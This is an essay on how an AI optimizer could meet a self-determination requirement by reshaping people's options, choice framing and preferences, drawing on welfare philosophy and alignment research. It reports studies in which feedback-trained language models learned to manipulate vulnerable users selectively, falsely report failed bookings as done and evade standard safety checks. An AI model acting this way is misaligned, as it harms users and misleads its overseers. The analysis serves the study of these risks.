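# Meeting an autonomy requirement by shaping what people want

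## What a self-determination requirement asks, and three ways around it

Personal autonomy, or self-government, means deciding for yourself how to live and acting on what you decide. Many philosophers count it among the things that make a life go well, so it is a natural requirement to give a powerful system whose job is to improve people's lives. The requirement would stop the system from simply imposing the plan it rates highest, since people would then have no say. But the system could still get the plan adopted by changing the choices people face, or the people themselves, until they pick the plan and approve of having picked it. Whether that would satisfy a requirement of self-determination is an old kind of question about welfare and autonomy. It also depends on how the requirement is worded, because an optimizer (a system that picks whatever actions score highest on its stated objective)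 works from the requirement as written.

### Autonomy as a part of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, even if she never finds out. Objective-list theorists name particular things that are good for a person in their own right. Fletcher's *Objective List Theories* characterises them by their denial that a thing is good for someone only because of her attitude to it. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well‐Being* (Rice 2013) gives a typical list of loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure.

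Someone designing an optimizer has a practical reason to prefer a list with autonomy on it. A system told only to produce happiness could do so by means nobody wants, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. One of his examples, repeated in Agar's *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), is the goal "make us smile", which a system could achieve by paralysing everyone's face into a permanent grin. Adding a clause to the goal may not solve the problem. A commentary from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains that if the designers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the system can instead stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. According to Bostrom, greater intelligence wouldn't solve it either, since a system could understand exactly what its designers meant and still pursue only the goal they wrote down. Agar thinks progress in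 AI will probably bring a solution, though he grants that nobody had one when he wrote.

Measuring welfare by satisfied desires instead of happiness creates a different loophole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes Derek Parfit's case of a person who can start taking a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for more of it every morning. The drug is free and never runs out. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, she has reason to start, because she would have a new desire each morning and could satisfy it. An optimizer scored on that sum could do well by giving people desires that are easy to satisfy.

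Some list theorists include autonomy to answer the complaint that a list of goods tells people what is good for them over their own objections. By autonomy they mean living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Some go further and say that the other goods benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them. This protects her from having goods she doesn't care about pressed on her, but it also lets an optimizer earn credit for such a good by first making her want it.

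Hooker gives the most explicit argument for counting autonomy as an element of welfare in *The Elements of Well-Being*. He imagines two lives equal in pleasure, friendship, achievement and knowledge, and as similar as possible in other ways, except that one contains more autonomy. The more autonomous life seems better for the person who lives it. A sceptic can answer that more autonomy always brings more of the other goods, and that these explain the difference. Hooker replies that people who run their own lives also ruin friendships and fail at projects, so the other goods could be equal. If they are, the best explanation of the difference is that autonomy is itself an element of welfare. The argument rests on the judgement that the more autonomous life is better, and it offers little to readers who don't share that judgement.

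If autonomy is one item on a list of goods, other items can outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that imposing a plan on someone would give her 9 points of happiness and none of autonomy, while leaving her alone would give her 5 and 3. An optimizer that adds up the points would impose the plan, by 9 to 8. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) sets out and criticises the philosopher Wayne Sumner's theory, which instead makes autonomy a condition of welfare. Sumner holds that welfare is authentic happiness, so a person's satisfaction with her life counts only if it is informed and autonomous. It is informed when no further information would change her evaluation of her life. It is autonomous, roughly, when it isn't the product of things like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner's examples include the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife,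 who may report that they are satisfied. His complaint is that "they have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all", not that their values are mistaken.

Under Sumner's theory, the imposed plan in the example scores zero because its 9 points of happiness fail the autonomy test. This makes the theory much safer against crude imposition. But if a plan produces the same 9 points and also gets the person to pass the test, passing adds all 9 points under Sumner's theory, compared with the 3 points for autonomy under the additive scheme. Making autonomy a condition therefore increases what an optimizer gains by satisfying the letter of the test, so the exact criteria matter a great deal. Petersen observes that Sumner doesn't settle on an account of autonomy. Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, argues that what he does offer addresses the social origins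 of a person's values but misses attitudes with deeper psychological roots that can damage her welfare just as badly.

A businessman whose family and colleagues have deceived him for years may, on learning the truth, decide that his life was a farce or that it was a great life anyway. Petersen points out that, for Sumner, there is no right answer about which reaction he should have. Disclosure after the fact therefore doesn't settle much. A person who learns how a system steered her can still say that she is glad of the result, and if the system helped form the standards by which she judges, it has influenced that verdict too.

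### The naive autonomy item and its three levers

The simplest requirement a designer might write is this. A person has a set of options, O. The optimizer gets credit for her autonomy if

1. she picks an option x from O,
2. nobody coerces her, by force or threats, into picking it, and
3. she endorses x, meaning that she approves of the choice on reflection.

This is the naive autonomy item. It has some merit because the first clause excludes assigning people their lives, the second excludes threats of violence, and the third excludes choices that people make on impulse and disown an hour later.

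However, her choice depends on more than her will at that moment. It can be written as x = c(O, f, p), where f is the way the choice is presented to her (its wording, order, defaults and paperwork) and p is her preferences. The item places a condition on what she picks but not on how O, f and p came to be as they are. An optimizer with enough influence can therefore search over all three for a combination that makes x the option its plan requires. Her endorsement also depends on p, so if the optimizer changes p thoroughly enough, she will both pick that option and approve of it, and the clause meant to catch bad choices will not catch this one.

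Suppose a city puts an optimizer in charge of housing. Its objective combines residents' welfare with the cost of providing homes, and by far the cheapest plan is for everyone to live in small, identical flats. The objective also includes the naive autonomy item, so each resident must freely choose such a flat. Left to themselves, a few would, but most want a home that is bigger, older, or just different from their neighbours'.

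The system could change the options by no longer building or repairing any other kind of home, until the only alternatives to a flat are damp or two hours from work. It could change how the options are presented by sending every resident a form with a flat already ticked and making anyone who wants something else find the right office and supply six documents. Or it could change residents' preferences by filling what they watch and read, for some years before the move, with appealing lives in small flats, until a house with a garden seems like a chore to them.

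An inspector who applied the naive item to any of these policies would find nothing wrong. Each resident chose from a set of options, nobody threatened her, and she sincerely says she is content. Where the system changed the options, her contentment may be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that has changed to fit the options she has, typically without her noticing. The same result can arise without a machine. The Stanford entry on well-being describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age. He may stay, or leave to work as a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of the other two lives. He meets all three clauses, yet it is easy to think his life might have gone better for him outside.

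Hooker's own definition of autonomy is stricter than the naive item. He holds that a life contains autonomy to the extent that the person has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her value judgements, and she has considered those judgements at least once. He says Jill lacks autonomy if Jack severely restricts her important options or controls her choices by controlling her value judgements. This definition applies directly to two of the levers. It has little bearing on the third, presentation, except that a resident who keeps the ticked box out of fatigue may not be acting on her values.

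The harder problem is that the protective terms in Hooker's definition also need defining. A designer would have to say why forty floor plans for the same small flat don't count as a variety of important options. The demand for reflection is easy to meet, since the form could ask every resident to spend ten minutes considering what she values in a home. What the requirement rules out depends above all on what "controlling" someone's value judgements means, as opposed to informing or merely affecting them. Hooker lists rival answers, among them that a person's value judgements must themselves be autonomously produced, but he calls the questions too difficult to take up in his essay and assumes a working definition.

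### What the requirement does not ask

Personal autonomy is easily confused with freedom of action, moral responsibility and Kant's idea of autonomy, and a designer who protects one of these may fail to protect personal autonomy. Freedom of action is the ability to act without obstruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that a person who governs herself won't necessarily have more options, or the ones she most wants. A resident could also have every kind of home open to her and still lack autonomy, because she chooses among them on the strength of a desire that someone else installed. Someone who can't appreciate the difference between right and wrong might govern herself and yet not be morally responsible for the wrong she does. Autonomy in Kant's sense is the capacity to give oneself the moral law, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's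 *Autonomy* distinguishes from personal autonomy. The housing system has to respect personal autonomy, which concerns how a person runs her own life, often regardless of its moral content.

In the free will debate, incompatibilists about autonomy hold that we do not govern ourselves if events outside our control causally determine our motives, and that stories about mind control merely make this vivid. If they are right and determinism is true, no resident is autonomous under any housing policy, even one that leaves her alone. This may be correct as metaphysics, but it gives the designer no way to rank policies. An autonomy item meant to guide a system therefore has to distinguish causes that undermine autonomy from causes that don't, even though all of them may determine our motives equally.

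In the free-will debate, "manipulation" also has a special sense, typically the radical programming or reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, for example by neurological engineering or supernatural intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls this global manipulation and distinguishes it from the ordinary kind. In its example of ordinary manipulation, Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. After trying to give her reasons, he exaggerates the advantages of X, makes her feel guilty about preferring Y, nags her, or leads her to doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. Tonya keeps nearly all of her beliefs and values throughout, and might use them to resist.

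Most of what the housing system would do is ordinary manipulation at most. Its campaign to shape preferences starts as ordinary manipulation but could approach global manipulation with enough years and reach. How the two kinds relate is not well understood. According to the same entry, few philosophers have asked whether a guilt trip does on a small scale what reprogramming does completely.

Philosophers typically distinguish ordinary manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. The naive item forbids only coercion, so it allows all of Irving's methods.

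### Why a ban on shaping fails

The obvious repair, letting the system influence people's choices only by giving them reasons, is too strong as a general rule about influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation points out that if manipulation is every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and manipulation is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate, which few would accept. Some influence that doesn't work by giving reasons is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate, or mention one before the other, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear about survival. The housing system likewise has to list some home first.

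A ban on all preference shaping would prohibit even more. Everything a person wants is partly the result of something that happened to her. Parents and teachers form children's tastes long before the children can weigh reasons for them, and a good teacher hopes her pupils will come to care about new things. Friends constantly shape each other's preferences too, mostly by means other than argument. If all of this violated autonomy, no one would be autonomous, and the system would have no one's autonomy to respect.

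Deliberate shaping can be harmful even if some shaping is inevitable. The entry on manipulation illustrates this with a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but he uses this as an opportunity to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, some home must come first on the list, but that doesn't excuse a system's putting the flat first to influence people's choices.

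Every account of autonomy therefore has to say what separates influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy reports wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction are paradigm threats, but no agreement on what makes them threats. Some philosophers look at how a person's attitudes fit together now, others at whether she can respond to reasons, and others also at how she came by her desires. In the housing case, the distinction can be hard to draw. A resident visits a friend who lives in one of the small flats, has a lovely evening, and goes home wanting one. Friends ordinarily influence each other this way, but the housing system may have predicted the evening's effect before it gave the friend that flat and suggested the invitation.

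## Why a system scored on people's choices gains by changing what they want

An optimizer that can change what people want has reason to do so only if the change raises its score. In the housing example it would, because most residents disliked the cheapest plan. But a system can also gain by changing people's preferences when it has no plan to promote and its only task is to satisfy them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out when this happens in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it scored higher by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and she goes back to eating fast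 food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, although her earlier self, who gave the instruction, might be horrified.

Alice's meals pass the naive autonomy item because she picks them freely and approves of them. But "she approves" must refer to a particular time, and what the optimizer gains by influencing her depends on which time the designer picks.

### A model in which preferences can change

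In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The standard mathematical model for this is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S that the world can be in, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores every step. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps. R stays the same throughout, so using R to represent a person's preferences means assuming that they never change.

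Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything about the person that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule T gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as her surroundings. The score for a step becomes R(θ, s, a), the rating a person in cognitive state θ would give action a in state s.

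Carroll and colleagues informally define these ratings, R, as whatever the best available method for learning people's preferences would report if applied to her in that cognitive state. Such methods pick up her biases and passing moods along with her values, so the ratings don't measure how well her life is going. The authors doubt that anyone could find a person's "true" reward function, or even that there is one.

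Alice can rate the same meal differently in January and in June, so a designer has to decide which of her ratings count. The three obvious answers each give the optimizer a different total to maximise. In the table, t runs from 0 to H − 1.

| Scoring by | The optimizer maximises | Who judges the step at time t |
|---|---|---|
| current preferences | the sum of R(θ(t), s(t), a(t)) | the person as she is at time t |
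| final preferences | the sum of R(θ(H), s(t), a(t)) | the person as she is at the end |
| initial preferences | the sum of R(θ(0), s(t), a(t)) | the person as she was at the start |

Each of these objectives has a rough counterpart in practice. A recommender system trained on clicks learns from what the user wants at the moment she clicks, so its objective resembles her current preferences (the paper calls this real-time reward). Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually ask people to compare responses after reading them, which is closer to using their final preferences. Developers who first learn a model of what a user wants and then train a system against that fixed model are using something like her initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that these resemblances hold under simplifying assumptions.

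Whether a system influenced someone also depends on how she would have changed without it. The model's baseline is how her cognitive state would have developed if the system had always done nothing. A policy influences her if it makes some course of development more or less likely than it was under that baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under that objective influences her.

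This definition is deliberately broad and doesn't require the system to have intentions. Suppose an objective rewards a system purely for acting at random, and random actions happen to change people's preferences. The objective then creates an influence incentive, even though changing preferences adds nothing to the score. Earlier definitions would have treated the change as an accidental side effect. "Incentive" here describes which policies score best, and we can't infer from it what any trained system does.

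### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates being shown such material at −100 in his natural state and +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. The value of leaving him alone can be taken as 10 a step, the figure in a second example that the authors describe as mathematically identical.

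If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that time, a system that influences him at every step loses 100 points on the first step and earns 100 on each later one. Over H steps, its total is 100H − 200, compared with 10H for doing nothing.

| Horizon H | Always influence | Always do nothing | Gain from influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | −110 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
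| 10 | 800 | 100 | 700 |

From the third step on, the highest-scoring policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. Bob objects only once, because the first step changes what he wants and he gives his later ratings according to his new preferences.

This example gives no credit for autonomy. Suppose a designer adds a bonus b to the system's score for every step that Bob endorses at the time. If the system leaves him alone, he endorses all H steps and the bonus comes to bH. If it influences him, he objects to the first step and endorses the rest, so the bonus comes to b(H − 1). The gain from influence therefore falls by b, from 90H − 200 to 90H − 200 − b. (If doing nothing scored zero, the gain would be 100H − 200 − b.) With b = 100, ten times the value of an ordinary step, influence raises the score when the horizon is at least 4 steps. With b = 1,000, the threshold is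 14 steps. With b = 10,000, a thousand times the value of an ordinary step, it is 114 steps, or less than four months if each step is a day.

Even this overstates the bonus for leaving Bob alone, because it assumes that he endorses everything that happens when the system does so, and real people don't. If he would endorse only 80% of those steps, the bonus for leaving him alone is 0.8bH. Beyond five steps, that is less than the b(H − 1) the system gets by influencing him, so the bonus gives the system another reason to change him.

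Requiring endorsement, as Sumner's theory of welfare does, can make the problem worse. If a step counts only if Bob endorses it at the time, the total leaves out his −100 for the first act of influence, along with any benefit. By influencing him, the system then gives up only the 10 points it would have earned by leaving him alone, and it scores higher at any horizon of 2 or more.

### When influence is bound to pay

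Bob's numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result, their Theorem 1, for a class of problems with these features:

- the number of states and actions is finite, and nothing happens by chance;
- the person has two possible cognitive states, and starts in the uninfluenced one;
- only a particular action, in a situation the system can reach, moves her into the influenced one;
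- once there, she can't go back.

Suppose a system is scored at each step by the preferences a person has at that step. If some policy can influence her and then achieve a higher long-run average score than the system could achieve without ever influencing her, the system has an incentive to influence her over any sufficiently long horizon.

Intuitively, the system loses a fixed amount by getting her into the influenced state but gains A − B at every step afterwards, so with enough steps the gain makes up for any fixed loss. The bonus for endorsement fails for the same reason. If she endorses every step either way, the bonus adds b to both A and B and leaves their difference unchanged. Raising b, however far, only delays the point at which influencing her gives the system a higher total score.

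Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers whenever the system does nothing, but the result is the same because the system can keep showing him conspiracies. A more serious limit is that the theorem applies only when influence gives a lasting advantage. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influence is the best policy for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, but not at 16. For the housing system, this means that a campaign to make people love small flats raises the system's score in the long run only if the affection lasts or the system can renew it with little loss of points.

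Shortening the horizon removes incentives of Bob's kind but can create others. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets more clicks now but leaves readers disillusioned with its recommendations later. With a longer horizon, the recommender takes that disillusionment into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to the same paper.

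A defender of scoring by current preferences could reply that the policy is fine for Bob. If his ratings are accurate, he gains more as a conspiracy theorist than he loses by becoming one. This reply assumes that a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments and that Bob's ratings before and after the change are on a common scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The defender might also say that if Bob minded that much, he would have rated the first step far below −100, and lower still the longer he had to live with the result. Carroll and colleagues answer that if the earlier Bob may adjust his ratings to win the argument, so may the later Bob, and the two could keep adjusting them indefinitely.

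In the example that supplied the 10 points, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates the idea while she is tired, but once she is energised she welcomes it, even for future occasions when she will be tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and so is the best policy. Yet many people would be glad to have such a trainer, and few would want what happens to Bob. An influence incentive therefore doesn't show that the influence is wrong, and no rule based only on the scores can protect Bob without also forbidding Diana's trainer. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs some account of which changes of mind are a person's own, and the model doesn't contain one.

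### Moving the judge to the end or the beginning

Asking people at the end gives them time to live with the result and think about it, but it is also the easiest test for an optimizer to pass. Judged by Bob as he is after the last step, every act of influence scores +100, including the one he objected to when it happened. The gain is 90H, so influence raises the system's score even with a horizon of one step. The system gives up nothing to get the autonomy bonus, because the final Bob endorses the whole sequence. A clause that asks for approval "on reflection" comes close to this test if the designer collects the reflections afterwards.

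Judging a system by people's initial preferences seems much safer, because the system can't improve its score by later changing what they want. It does protect Bob. His original self rates every act of influence at −100, so the best policy is to leave him alone.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences. The best policy for the system is then to keep him one. Even if he drifts back to his natural state and wants the system to stop, the best policy is still to draw him back in, because his present wishes don't count toward its score. The paper calls this reward lock-in. In another of its examples, Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, though he would otherwise have come to question them. Recording his preferences again every so often may not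 help, since the system will have kept them from changing.

Keeping someone's preferences the same can involve as much shaping as changing them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in which a robot helps a human player make soup. The player can put onions in pots or carry plates of finished soup to the counter, and doing either job makes him like it more. Suppose he starts out liking only the plate job.

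A robot scored on the player's current preferences has an incentive to get in the way of the plates until he gives up and starts on the onions. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a person who enjoys onions has more to enjoy. A robot scored on his initial preferences has an incentive to stop him from putting even one onion in a pot, because that would give him a taste for the work. It blocks him even when the onion would have earned the team more points. In both cases, the robot controls what the player comes to want by blocking one of his options. The authors reasoned out these policies from the rules of the game and did not observe them.

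Scoring an assistant by a person's initial preferences can even lead it to push the person away from those preferences. The paper adapts another of Derek Parfit's cases, in which a man, here also named Derek, wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it. Judged by his original preferences, the assistant's best policy is to get him writing and keep him writing, but once he is a poet, he rates that life at −10 per step. By serving his original ambition, the assistant has changed him into someone who wants to stop. The paper notes that one can build similar examples in which the later person is as unhappy as one likes.

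Derek could choose to stay loyal to his first ambition, as people do with old commitments, and some readers may feel it deserves that loyalty. In the example, however, the assistant keeps up the pressure, and his later objections never count toward its score. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including several meant to restrain influence, and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

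### From an incentive to a learned behaviour

A proof about best policies doesn't show whether training would lead a real system to one. Researchers first studied this question in recommender systems. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where a learning system's outputs change the data it later receives, as when a news feed changes its readers' interests. In 2021 Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh used "user tampering" to describe a recommender shifting its users' opinions because this makes them more engaged later. Both groups demonstrated the effect on simple simulated users.

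Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did something similar with language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe, and had it converse with users simulated by other language models. The users' reactions served as the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Without instructing the model to manipulate anyone, the researchers trained it on these ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

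The 128,000 different opening situations fell into four kinds of use. In the first, a user talked to a therapy chatbot about something like a craving for drugs. In the second, a user wanted a ticket, but the booking tool failed in a way visible only to the model. In the third, a user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, a user asked about politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage whatever tempted the user. The booking assistant learned to say the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea. When users were undecided about a harmful act, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. The researchers designed the simulations of undecided users so that users enjoyed the harmful act and then gave better ratings,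 which they admit is unrealistic.

The most important experiment for a self-determination requirement used a mixed population of simulated therapy users. Most gave good ratings only to sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful wishes. Background notes described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage those wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. It did so even when the notes didn't say who was gullible.

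A check that users in general were choosing freely and were happy with the advice would have found very little wrong with this model. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than before training. They also tried to prevent the behaviour by adding ordinary safety training, but this made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and instead tried more subtly to talk the user out of going.

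The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's own well-being, sometimes misreading the situation to do so. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer. Still, a designer can't take sincere-sounding concern for a user's welfare as evidence that the system is respecting that user.

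These experiments show that training can find manipulative policies in practice, including selective ones. They don't test the long-run trade-off in Theorem 1, because the model was optimised over only one or two turns of conversation. Attempts with up to ten turns were unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. All the users were simulated, and most kept the same wants throughout, so the model mainly learned whose approval was easy to get. Only the undecided users come close to being people whose minds the system changed, and they were simulated for just one decision.

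### What real users approve of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real users. It covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week of December 2025, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Language models rated the conversations so that researchers wouldn't have to read private ones. On a test set, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale from none to severe.

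Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might severely distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential was much more common when people talked about their personal lives. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

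Some conversations also showed signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, someone had adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, and in 0.018%, someone had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Many people in the latter group had sent a message that Claude drafted for them and regretted it. The phrase "it wasn't me" recurs in such conversations. These rates are probably too low, since a person who regrets a message may not come back and tell the chatbot.

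In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds. Where the harm had actually occurred, people who had adopted a distorted belief still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted against their values, or made judgements that weren't their own, gave ratings well below average.

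Because of that split, the endorsement clause of the naive autonomy item caught only the people who had noticed that something was wrong and missed those whose beliefs had changed along with their situation. An optimizer rewarded for thumbs up would learn to prevent regret, either by giving better help or by keeping people from noticing that anything was wrong.

Sharma and colleagues are cautious about how much of this they attribute to Claude. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Users in conversations with high disempowerment potential also tended to seek a verdict or a script, so the ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer to someone. In the rated sample, disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025.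 This roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers decline to blame the models, because the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed and users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles.

Developers also don't usually train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They often train a separate preference model to predict which responses people would prefer, and then use its scores. The authors tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. So real users' approval creates the kind of pressure the theory predicts, but in this test the preference model neither passed on much of that pressure nor did much to remove it. Because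 the study looked at each conversation in isolation, it can't show whether anyone's wants changed afterwards.

### Do feeds change people for good?

Experiments on social media feeds do follow people over time, and most have found small effects. In the autumn of 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the usual algorithmic one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly differed from those of other users. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported on nearly 9,000 people who had used an imitation of YouTube, where the researchers could vary how slanted the recommendations were. The slant affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions.

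Such results count against the idea that a recommender can remake a person within weeks, but they count less against the argument about incentives. A commercial feed is built to hold attention, so that argument gives a reason to expect a change in someone's politics only if the change makes her scroll more. Attitudes did shift when researchers selected posts for that purpose. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the feeds of consenting X users for ten days, showing them more or less content hostile to the other party, and moved their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the experiment was short and tested only one kind of adjustment.

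The best evidence of a lasting change comes from another experiment on X, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in 2026. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on some current issues, although their party loyalties stayed the same. People who switched away from it didn't move back by a comparable amount. The researchers explain this by suggesting that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was off. Users had chosen to follow each of those accounts. Because the change lasted, X's users were more like the person in Theorem 1, who has no way back, than like Bob, who recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone.

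## Shrinking the options until people want what is left

A system that controls housing or jobs can change what people want by taking something away and waiting until they stop wanting it. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox who can't reach a bunch of grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory around the fox in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), an essay he reworked for his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He was criticizing utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare and often measures welfare by how far people get what they want. On that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox harms nobody, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for giving them to somebody else.

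### How giving up can raise a satisfaction score

When someone loses an option she wants, continuing to want it creates an uncomfortable tension that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. She can relieve it by coming to think less of what she lost. Her desire and frustration then fade, and if anyone asks, she truthfully says she is content. This happens without her deciding to do it, or "behind my back", as Elster puts it.

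Suppose a resident in the housing example has ten equally strong wants about her home. Her house meets seven of them, and a small flat would meet four. The system removes houses from her options, she moves to the flat, and after a while she loses the six wants it can't meet, such as a garden and a workshop. If the system scores her satisfaction as the share of her current wants that are met, it rises from 70% to 100%, but if it counts the wants that are met, her score falls from seven to four.

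| Score | In the house | In the flat, at first | In the flat, once six wants have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of wants met | 7 of 10, or 70% | 4 of 10, or 40% | 4 of 4, or 100% |
| wants met minus wants unmet | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| number of wants met | 7 | 4 | 4 |

A system that maximises the share of wants met eventually scores higher with the flat than with the house, although the flat hasn't improved. If the six wants last a year and then vanish all at once, the two policies have the same total score after two years, and the flat is ahead from then on. If unmet wants are subtracted from met ones, the flat eventually scores only as well as the house, but it is cheaper, so a system that also counts costs may still choose it. Counting only the wants met doesn't reward removing the unmet ones, but it does reward giving people new wants that are easy to satisfy, as in Parfit's drug example.

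According to Elster, people who adapt also tend to give up more than they have to. If the resident loses interest even in the balcony her flat has, her score is 3 of 3, which is still 100%. The system could then leave balconies off the next building without lowering her score.

Opening up options can have the opposite effect. A classic study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the branches where the chances of promotion were better. Good chances may have raised hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers may instead have begun to want promotion only where it was common enough to be worth wanting. He makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution. He imagines villagers who are content with little until industry makes them richer and gives them wants that outrun their incomes. Suppose their total satisfaction falls from 100 to 80, but with their new wants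 they would rate a return to village life at only 60. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to prefer the original village. Elster finds this unacceptable, because the townspeople's wants are more autonomous and autonomy must sometimes outweigh satisfaction. He doesn't say how much weight autonomy should get. Without a number for that weight, the housing system has reason never to bring back houses, since residents who could have gardens again might start to miss them.

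Psychologists have found that people respond differently to a restriction when it is final. In 2002 Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students choose one of their own prints to keep, and students who couldn't change their minds afterwards liked their print more than students who could. In 2012 Kristin Laurin and colleagues found that people became more favourable to a lower city speed limit when told it was certain to come in, and more hostile when told it might still fail. Wanting a house is very different from having an opinion about a print or a speed limit, but these experiments suggest that an optimizer would do better to remove an option permanently than to make it scarce.

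Elster might doubt that a system could exploit this on purpose. He distinguishes adaptation, which originates in the person, from manipulation, in which others set out to shape her wants. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he argues that rulers can give their subjects convenient beliefs and values only if they aren't trying to. That may be true of the ancient rulers Veyne studied, but a system can remove an option without persuading anyone. The housing system only has to detect that satisfaction recovers after houses disappear. The resident's preference is then adaptive in Elster's sense even though the system planned for it, and a rule against manipulating people's wants might not cover it.

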